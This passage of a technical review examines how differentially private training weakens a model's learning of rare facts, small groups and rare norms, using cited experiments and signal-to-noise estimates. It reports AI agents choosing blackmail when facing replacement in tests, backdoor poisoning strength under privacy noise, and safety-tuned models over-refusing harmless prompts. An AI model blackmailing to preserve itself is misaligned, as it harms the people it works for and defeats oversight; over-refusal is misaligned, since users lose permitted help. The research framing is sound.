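Here Λ is a clipping factor, which is smaller when clipping is heavier, γ is the group's share of the data, ‖u‖ is the strength of the feature that identifies the group, T is the number of steps, and F is the ratio of ‖u‖ to the noise. The first term shrinks as the model learns, the second comes from limited data, and the third comes from privacy noise.

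The formula separates the three causes of harm.

- **Clipping** makes the first term shrink more slowly and raises the other two.
- **Noise** raises only the third term.
- **Imbalance** has the same effect as clipping. If two groups differ only in size, and one supplies 5% of the data and the other 95%, the second and third terms are 19 times larger for the small group.

DP-SGD's noise is proportional to the clipping length, so halving that length halves both Λ and the noise, and the two changes cancel in the third term. A shorter clipping length therefore slows learning without increasing the privacy term. Because this is an upper bound, it shows how the loss could grow but not how much it will grow in a particular model.

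*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a feature that every member of a class shares from details peculiar to individual examples. A model can recognize typical members by the shared feature, but it may need the details to recognize unusual ones. In the paper's analysis, clipping shrinks the updates that store these details, and noise then disrupts what remains. With enough noise, adding unusual examples to the data no longer improves the error bound.

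In a test on artificial data, a network learned the shared feature and the details about equally well with ordinary training, but learned the shared feature much better than the details with private training. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on two standard image sets. Ordinary training gave nearly the same accuracy on typical and unusual images, while private training at ε = 8 gave markedly lower accuracy on the unusual ones. These experiments used clipping and noise together, so they do not show how much harm each caused.

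### Small groups and social bias

In 2019 Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that private training reduced accuracy more for minority groups than for majority groups. In a model that identified gender from photographs, it widened an existing accuracy gap between white and black faces. Zhang and colleagues note that later theoretical work showed differential privacy can rule out exactly equal error rates between groups, even when the learner knows the full distribution of the data.

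The evidence from language models is less consistent. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* cites four studies as evidence that privacy reduces fairness in these models. But in one of them, Hansen and colleagues (2024) found that privacy widened the performance gaps between groups under ordinary training and narrowed them when training concentrated on the worst-performing group. They suggest that the noise kept the models from overfitting.

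Accuracy gaps between groups are a different problem from social bias in the text a model writes. A common test of such bias compares the probability a model gives to a stereotyped sentence with the probability it gives to a similar sentence without the stereotype. If noise makes the model less certain about everything, its preference for the stereotyped sentence might fall from 80% to 60%, which would look like an improvement. But the same model could also have failed to learn from the few training texts that described the group accurately. A lower bias score after private training is therefore weak evidence that the model treats people more fairly.

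Feldman suggests giving groups different privacy budgets to balance their losses. This would mean weaker protection for the small group, whose members may already be easier to identify.

### New facts in private fine-tuning

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff* gives the most direct evidence on how private training affects factual knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model whose training data end in 2020. The fine-tuning data combined 124 Wikipedia articles on AI, mostly about newer products and models, and 231 science articles written after 2020 with 20,000 other Wikipedia articles. The privacy protection applied to individual sequences of 512 tokens.

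The researchers then gave each model an article's title and had it write the article. Another language model split the generated text into separate claims and checked each one against the real article. The table shows the average percentage of claims that the real article supported. The last column covers 250 older articles that were in GPT-J's original training data but that the researchers left out of the fine-tuning.

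| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 | 29.7 |
| Fine-tuned without the new articles | 30.3 | 52.6 | not reported |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 | 30.4 |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 | 29.5 |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 | 30.6 |

A model can make many correct claims without having seen an article, so learning is best measured by the gain over the model fine-tuned without the new articles. For the AI articles, the gain was 7.4 points with ordinary training, 3.5 at ε = 16 and 1.3 at ε = 8. For the science articles, it was 3.5, 1.0 and 0.9. Private training therefore lost between about half and four fifths of the new knowledge, although the differences in the table look small. On the AI articles, the gap between ordinary training and ε = 16 was not statistically significant when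 the researchers compared only the lowest-scoring article each model wrote on each topic.

Besides adding noise, private fine-tuning used batches of 4,096, while ordinary fine-tuning used batches of 8, so the ordinary model received about 380 times as many updates. Some of the loss may come from that difference, although private training needs large batches to work well.

Private fine-tuning hardly affected GPT-J's existing knowledge. On the older articles, all the models scored within about a point of one another. This suggests that developers can protect a sensitive fine-tuning set without damaging what the model learned earlier, but that the model learns new information in the protected data less well.

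Five computer science students checked some of the claims about AI by hand. Among articles that the automatic method had rated highly, they judged 51% of the ordinary model's claims true, compared with 43% of the private model's (ε = 16). The real article supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's. Among low-rated articles, the share of true claims was almost the same for both models, but the real article supported fewer of the private model's claims. The students agreed only moderately with the automatic method about which claims had support, so its exact scores are uncertain.

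### Confident-sounding errors instead of gaps

The private models wrote almost as many claims as the ordinary one, rather than leaving out facts they had not learned, and more of their claims were false. On the AI articles, they averaged 10.2 claims per article at ε = 8, compared with 11.1 for the model trained without privacy. For example, the private models repeatedly described AlphaEvolve, a Google AI system that develops algorithms, as a shooter video game. The ordinary model was also wrong, describing it as a tool for generating molecular structures.

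The researchers attribute this to noise, which flattens a model's predictions by spreading probability over more possible next words. They counted how many words it took to cover 90% of the probability, and the number rose as ε fell. Flattening left the most likely words much the same for the older articles, but for the new ones the likely words in the private and ordinary models overlapped less, which gave wrong answers more chance to appear.

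They illustrated this with a much simpler model that learned which words follow which. Of 25,000 possible statements, 2,000 were true. The model trained on 200 samples of the true statements and then generated new ones. Adding more noise to its word counts steadily raised the share of false statements it generated. Duplicating some training facts instead, which made the model overconfident about them, modestly reduced that share.

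Ordinary measures of quality can miss this problem. More of the claims made by the private GPT-J models were false, but their text often had a lower average perplexity than the ordinary model's, which usually indicates more fluent writing. A method that adds less noise to the most important parameters did not solve the problem, and the researchers found flaws in its privacy proof.

### VaultGemma's factual recall

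Private pretraining affects a much larger body of knowledge. The researchers ran the same writing test on VaultGemma and several models trained without privacy.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| Gemma 2B | 49.6 | 51.4 | 29.3 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

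VaultGemma did worse than every ordinary Gemma model on all three sets. On the science articles, it scored about the same as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that could not have trained on them, even though VaultGemma's training data probably included them.

The VaultGemma team's tests show a similar weakness. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions that a model must answer in its own words, VaultGemma scored 11.24% and Gemma 3 1B scored 39.75%. The other three tests in the table below come from the earlier comparison of these models. They are multiple-choice, so a model can score 25% to 33% by guessing, and the last column subtracts that score before comparing the models.

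| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | VaultGemma's margin over guessing, as a share of Gemma 3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | 81% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 58% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 39% |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 28% |

Factual recall dropped most, as the long-tail argument predicts, but the drop on HellaSwag was nearly as large. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of privacy, because the models differ in other ways. Gemma 3 has a newer design and different training data. Gemma 2 2B shares VaultGemma's data mixture but has about twice as many parameters, which helps a model store facts. Isolating the effect would require training VaultGemma's exact design on the same data without clipping or noise, and no one has published such a test.

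### How often a fact must appear

The researchers also tested repetition directly, using invented facts such as the capital of a fictional country. They split 30 facts into six groups of five and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes through the data. Each fact appeared 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times per pass, depending on its group. They counted a group as learned if the model gave the correct answers an average probability of at least 0.5.

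Without noise, a pretrained GPT-2 learned even the facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass. At ε = 13 and ε = 6, it learned none, although the most frequent facts appeared 900 times over the whole run. For ε = 1,311, the paper gives two conflicting thresholds for the pretrained model, 7 and 30 repetitions per pass, and its appendix does not resolve the conflict. A GPT-2 that started from random parameters needed 30 repetitions per pass at that ε and learned none of the facts at any stricter setting.

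The model failed because of the noise in this particular training setup, not because the privacy guarantee requires it to fail. At ε = 13, the guarantee lets a single example multiply the probability of an outcome by more than 400,000, and group privacy allows far more for a fact with 60 copies. But the 30 facts produced only about 580 training examples per pass, and the batches averaged 64 examples. At ε = 13, the noise multiplier divided by the batch size was about 9,000 times as large as in VaultGemma's training. The exact thresholds are therefore weak evidence about training on a large dataset, where the same ε requires much less noise per example.

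The experiment helps separate the effect of noise from that of clipping, because the researchers clipped gradients to the same length in every run, including the one without noise. Clipping alone did not stop the model from learning a fact that it saw 15 times in total, while a noise multiplier of just 0.1 made learning much harder. But every example in this test taught an unfamiliar fact, so the rare examples did not compete with a large majority of well-predicted ones. In ordinary data, clipping could also reduce the rare examples' share of each step.

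## Whether rare but important norms would be lost

A *rare norm* is a rule of conduct that few training examples state or show but whose absence would be harmful. No one appears to have published a test of whether a model trained under a per-example cap still learns such norms. The available evidence is about rare facts and small groups, which are not close matches for rare norms. A model has to learn a fact more or less exactly, but it may be able to work out a norm from a broader principle. The small groups in image datasets look different from the majority, while a case that calls for a rare norm can look almost the same as one that does not.

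### Four ways a norm can be rare

Some norms apply often, but few texts state them. For example, people regularly ask how to clear rats from a barn or how densely to stock a fish farm, but few texts discuss how much weight the animals' suffering deserves. Most other training examples don't address this question, so under a cap the main obstacle to learning the norm from these few texts is the noise. Clipping may also reduce these texts' influence only slightly, since a text about animal welfare can be ordinary prose that the model predicts well.

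Other norms seldom apply. For example, an AI agent that manages a company's email might discover that the company plans to replace it, and also find information it could use for blackmail. Few training examples describe anything similar, and a cap limits the influence of each. If the norm against blackmail were lost, ordinary tests would not reveal it, because the norm makes no difference to ordinary work.

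Some norms are rare because few people hold them. Many Aboriginal Australian communities avoid naming people who have recently died, while most raters elsewhere would probably prefer an obituary that gives the name. A cap on each person's influence gives every rater the same limited say, but this can still leave a minority's answer with almost no probability, as in the earlier example of preference training. The model has to learn when the norm applies from only a few people's comparisons.

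A norm can also be an exception to a common pattern. For example, a support chatbot should keep users' confidences, except when someone's life is in danger. The training data may contain thousands of examples of it keeping a confidence and perhaps a dozen of it alerting someone. Because the conversations look alike, much of the exception's gradient points against the gradients of the ordinary examples. A cap on each example's influence probably hinders the learning of exceptions most, since their gradients have to overcome the common pattern as well as the noise.

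### The argument for expecting a loss

The argument that a cap would make a model lose rare norms has three premises.

1. The model predicts examples of a rare norm poorly, so their gradients are long.
2. Clipping shortens long gradients the most, so these examples lose much of their weight.
3. The weight they keep adds up to so little that noise obscures it.

The model may already predict these examples fairly well if the norm appeared in its pretraining data. Fine-tuning then only has to train it to act on what it has learned. *DataRx* (2026), a study of how to choose safety examples for fine-tuning, suggests this as one reason a few are often enough. *LIMA* (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, only 13 of which concerned safety. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, though it did worse when that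 intent was implicit. Thirteen examples could hardly have taught it what makes a request dangerous, so it must have learned most of that in pretraining.

But pretraining can also supply the wrong norm. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail in tests like the email example. The models' safety training had consisted mostly of chat, with no examples of an agent using tools. The researchers concluded that in this unfamiliar setting the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining and treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story about an AI. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Capping each example's influence during pretraining would weaken both good and bad influences of this kind, and VaultGemma's poor factual recall suggests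 that it could weaken them considerably.

The effect of clipping depends on whether other examples contradict the norm. Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, illustrate this with a program that estimates the mean of a set of numbers, 60% of them near 0 and 40% near 1. The correct answer is 0.4. Each number's gradient is its distance from the current estimate. With a clipping length of 0.1, every number near 1 pulls the estimate up with a strength of only 0.1, while every number near 0 pulls it down with a strength equal to the estimate itself. The two sides balance when

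0.6 × estimate = 0.4 × 0.1,

which gives an estimate of about 0.07. As the clipping length approaches zero, so does the estimate, and training becomes a majority vote.

If an exception should apply in 5% of cases that otherwise look identical, the same calculation gives the exception a weight of about 0.5%. The problem shrinks if the model learns a feature that separates the exceptions, such as a mention of suicide, because the exception then no longer competes with the rule. But clipping can slow the learning of that feature. In Zhang and colleagues' theory of long-tailed data, a class's clipping factor is the clipping length divided by the sum of the strength of the feature its members share and the variability of their other details. A norm that appears in many different forms would therefore lose more to clipping than one that always appears in the same form.

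### How few examples can teach a norm

In several experiments, models learned to refuse harmful requests from few examples, though none of the experiments capped each example's influence. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) added safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and found that 500 to 1,000 were enough to make the models much less harmful. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) achieved about the same safety with 700 selected examples as with the full set of 40,000. A single example can even restore refusals after fine-tuning has weakened them, and Zhang and colleagues found that it mattered little which of several aligned models wrote it.

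The examples were few but not always rare in the data. The 500 examples added to 20,000 made up 2.4% of the total, and the single repair example was the entire batch. Refusing harmful requests is also a norm that aligned models have already learned well.

To learn the exceptions to a rule, a model needs examples of them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model on 2,400 random examples from a set of harmful requests. On average, it gave unsafe answers to 2% of harmful test prompts but refused 52% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming. They then built a set of the same size that included 1,200 harmless but alarming requests with helpful answers. The model trained on this set still refused 28% of the harmless prompts, and its unsafe answers rose to 4%. Overall, the new set gave a better balance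 than an existing one with 262,000 examples.

Animal welfare is a better test case for a norm that few texts state. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 synthetic documents that linked compassion for animals with good results and with being a helpful AI. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on a similar number of questions and answers. The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the format may not explain the difference. Training on the documents also made a model more compassionate towards humans than training on documents about urban density did, even though the animal welfare documents never mentioned humans.

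If a norm can spread this way, a general principle might cover cases that are rare in the training data. But the model has to learn the right principle, and demonstrations alone may not identify it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained one model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. They then trained both models to prefer those cheeses. The first model went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second favoured more pro-American political positions.

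The same method cut the number of demonstrations needed to prevent misbehaviour in tests like the email example by a factor of 10 to 60. It used 41 million tokens of explanatory documents, so the norm remained common in the training data even with fewer demonstrations. A cap could do harm by weakening the influence of the few documents that explain why a rule exists, even if the model still learned the behaviour they describe.

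Repeating similar demonstrations is less effective. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI declined to misbehave in situations much like those in the test. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethical reasons, it fell to about 3%. Training on 3 million tokens in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of situations resembling the test.

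Goel, Hu and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing norms under a cap on each example's influence, in *Differentially Private Steering for Large Language Model Alignment*. They steered models towards or away from seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and willingness to accept correction. For each demonstration, they measured how the model's internal activity differed between a desirable and an undesirable answer. They clipped these differences, averaged them and added noise, then added the result to the model's activity while it wrote, with little loss of performance.

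But every demonstration showed the behaviour, so the norm was not rare. The clipped differences had a length of at most 1, and the noise in any direction had a standard deviation of 0.02. If all the demonstrations agreed perfectly, the signal could be 50 times as strong as the noise in that direction. If only one in 100 showed the norm and the rest were irrelevant to it, the signal would be half as strong as the noise.

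### Estimating the signal and the noise

Suppose that k of the n training examples in DP-SGD teach a norm, and that each of their gradients has the maximum length C after clipping and points in the same direction. A batch of B examples includes Bk/n of them on average, so they add an average of CBk/n to the summed gradient in that direction at each step, or TCBk/n over T steps.

The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of σC at each step, and therefore √T·σC after T steps. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

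(T·C·B·k/n) / (√T·σ·C) = √T·Bk/(nσ).

With n = 100,000, B = 1,000, T = 1,000 and σ = 1, the run makes ten passes through the data.

| Examples that teach the norm, k | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 3 |
| 100 | 32 |

The noise largely obscures the signal from a single example, but the signal from 100 is clear. The signal-to-noise ratio is the same as the approximate measure μ used earlier for the influence of k poisoned examples. A guarantee strong enough to hide all k examples as a group would also keep the model from learning much from them.

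The estimate assumes favourable conditions. The signal is weaker if the gradients are shorter than C or only partly aligned. For example, if each gradient has only 30% of its length in the shared direction, the ratio for 100 examples falls from 32 to 9.5. The estimate also ignores opposing gradients from other data, which are likely when the norm is an exception to a general rule. If 10,000 ordinary examples each push the other way with 1% of the strength of a clipped gradient, they cancel the 100 examples completely. Finally, the estimate assumes plain gradient descent and a shared direction that stays the same throughout training.

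A high ratio does not guarantee learning either, because noise in every other direction also affects the model. Applying the formula to the rare-fact experiment in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* gives a rough check. The pretrained GPT-2 learned facts with a ratio of about 150, but not those with a ratio of 110 or 77. If the same threshold applies, a norm in the run above would need roughly 350 to 490 examples, well above the 100 that seemed safe. A norm the model has already partly learned might need far fewer examples than an invented fact.

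For VaultGemma, the ratio is about 0.02 per sequence, so the stricter standard would require between 5,000 and 7,500 sequences, less than one in a million of those it trained on. Capped pretraining could probably preserve a norm that thousands of web pages state clearly. A norm that appears in ten documents would have a ratio of 0.2 and would almost certainly be lost.

### The same limit applies to norms and poison

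The formula does not depend on what the examples teach, so k poisoned examples with fully clipped, aligned gradients also have a ratio of √T·Bk/(nσ). Raising σ weakens a norm and a backdoor by the same factor, and lowering it strengthens both. In the Amulet experiment, private training suppressed a backdoor made with 67 records but not one made with 3,367. The same training would probably have suppressed an equally unfamiliar rule taught by 67 honest records.

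An attacker may even have an advantage over developers teaching a rare norm. Poisoned examples can share the same trigger and wording, which keeps their gradients aligned, and if the trigger appears nowhere else, no other examples counteract it. Examples of a norm usually vary more and may conflict with a common pattern. With 100 examples of each, a backdoor with 90% alignment would have a ratio of 28, compared with 9.5 for a norm with 30% alignment. The norm's main advantages don't depend on the cap. Pretraining may already support the norm, and developers can add more examples of it.

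Defences that filter out unusual data have a similar problem. In federated learning, participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) found that filtering out attackers who exploit unusual inputs also excludes honest participants with diverse data. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2021) found that one backdoor defence could make a model less fair, especially when participants' data differed more. To favour a rare norm over poison, developers need information besides the size of the gradient, such as who supplied the example or what it teaches.

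### Repeating or exempting trusted data

Developers can write examples of a norm themselves and repeat them. In the run above, 350 copies of one example would make up only about 0.35% of the data and would meet the lower end of the stricter standard. The copies get weaker privacy protection as a group, but this hardly matters if the text is public. The bigger problem is that a model may learn the wording of identical copies without learning the principle. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* also found that too many safety examples make a model refuse harmless requests.

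Repetition works only for norms that someone has thought of, so the choice of examples matters. Li, Yu and colleagues select prompts that together activate as many safety-related features inside a model as possible. They score each feature by how much higher its log-odds of appearing are in safety data than in general data. A feature that appears in 0.1% of safety prompts and 0.01% of general ones scores 2.3, although the difference in frequency is only 0.09 percentage points. This scoring helps the selection include rare subjects, but only those already in the pool of prompts.

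Another option is to exempt trusted examples from the cap. At each step, the program would compute the usual clipped, noisy average for the protected data, then add an ordinary gradient from the trusted set. The privacy guarantee for the protected data would still hold, because the trusted gradient depends on the protected data only through the model's parameters, which the noise already protects.

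The trusted gradient could have a very large effect. Suppose that, in the same run, it adds 0.01C to the average at every step, always in the same direction. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 0.001C per step, so after 1,000 steps the total shift is about 316 times the standard deviation of the accumulated noise. That equals the effect of 1,000 fully clipped examples, even if the trusted set contains only one example.

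The same calculation applies to a mistaken or malicious example in the trusted set, so developers would have to check that set much more carefully than ordinary data. Even well-intentioned examples can fall short. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the final step of rewriting the answers in their advice conversations to follow Claude's principles more closely, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

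### Setting limits by source

A less drastic choice is to give each source its own clipping length. Suppose the noise is set for a length of 1, which applies to web text, while expert-reviewed documents get a length of 10. Ten reviewed documents with long, aligned gradients could then reach a ratio of 32 instead of 3. But the guarantee would also allow each reviewed document ten times as much influence μ, and attackers would have a strong reason to get their texts into the reviewed collection.

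Ganesh and colleagues apply a related idea by protecting some of a company's secrets more strongly than others. They argue that varying the protection helps most when the developer owns the data. Outsiders have no stake in the model's success, so if they can choose their own protection, they will choose the strongest available. The approach therefore suits norms that developers write themselves. It is less helpful for norms that only a few people hold, because those people would have to accept weaker privacy for the model to learn from them.

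### Adaptive and smooth clipping

Developers can also change how clipping works. *Adaptive clipping* adjusts the clipping length C during training so that a chosen share of gradients exceeds some multiple of it. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the update is

C ← C · e^(0.2(b − 0.5)),

where b is a noisy estimate of the share of gradients longer than 2.5C. As the model learns the common examples, their gradients shrink and b falls. If b stayed at 0.1 for 50 steps, C would shrink to about 2% of its starting value. It would then clip all the remaining long gradients to a tiny length, which produces the majority vote described above.

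Zhao and colleagues prevent this by setting a minimum for C. They tested the method on pictures of clothing, some of which are easy to confuse, and on handwritten digits with one digit made rare. Accuracy on the worst class was more than 10 percentage points higher than with adaptive clipping without a minimum. It was 7 points higher than with a method that rescales every gradient to nearly the same length, and 5 points higher than with a constant clipping length. Estimating b uses very little of the privacy budget. The minimum is one more setting for developers to tune, but 0.1 worked nearly as well as a tuned value in these tests.

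*Smooth clipping* replaces the sharp cutoff with a curve. *SoftAdaClip* (Soleymani, Dadsetan and Rudzicz, 2025) multiplies each gradient g by tanh(C/‖g‖), which keeps its length below C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 1 shrinks to 0.76 and one of length 9 to 0.996. Ordinary clipping would make both equally long, so the smooth version gives the poorly predicted example about 31% more weight than the other. It barely distinguishes between very long gradients, since lengths of 20 and 1,000 both become almost exactly 1.

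Soleymani and colleagues combined this curve with adaptive clipping and tested it on hospital notes, intensive-care records and income data at ε = 8. They measured the gap in loss between groups defined by gender, age or ethnicity. Their method gave the smallest gap in 7 of 9 comparisons, and reduced it by up to 87% compared with DP-SGD and 48% compared with ordinary adaptive clipping. Accuracy was at most 1% lower than with adaptive clipping. The curve did not reduce the gaps consistently when the clipping length was fixed.

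The gap between groups can shrink even when the disadvantaged group does worse. On the income data, Soleymani and colleagues compared their results with those of an earlier method. The gap fell from 0.21 to 0.168, but the loss rose from 0.18 to 0.364 for women and from 0.39 to 0.532 for men. A norm matters when it applies, and a comparison between groups does not measure whether the model follows it then.

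These methods can increase a rare norm's influence relative to common examples, but they cannot raise the signal-to-noise ratio above the earlier estimate. That estimate already assumes that every example contributes the maximum, and C cancels out of its formula. If only one example teaches the norm, no choice of clipping curve can make its signal stand out from the noise.

### Teaching norms after capped pretraining

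Developers could instead pretrain with a cap and teach norms afterwards without one. The repair of refusals described earlier suggests this could work for familiar norms.

However, teaching norms only after pretraining can work less well than also including them in pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a model whose pretraining data included extra text about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for a model pretrained on the ordinary data, even though both received identical post-training. Capping each example's influence during pretraining might weaken this early effect, although text that appears thousands of times would probably still influence the model.

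Norms taught late can also fade. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment, the model trained on documents about animals led by 36 percentage points at first. Its lead fell to 6 points (47.9% to 41.7%) after training on 2,500 unrelated instruction examples, and to half a point (52.2% to 51.7%) after 5,000. *Alignment Pretraining* found more lasting effects. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest this may be because its models were trained on the documents before they had learned to follow instructions. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's principles lasted through later reinforcement learning. Until researchers know why some effects last and others fade, developers who teach a norm after capped pretraining would need to test for it again after every later stage of training, and perhaps repeat the examples each time.
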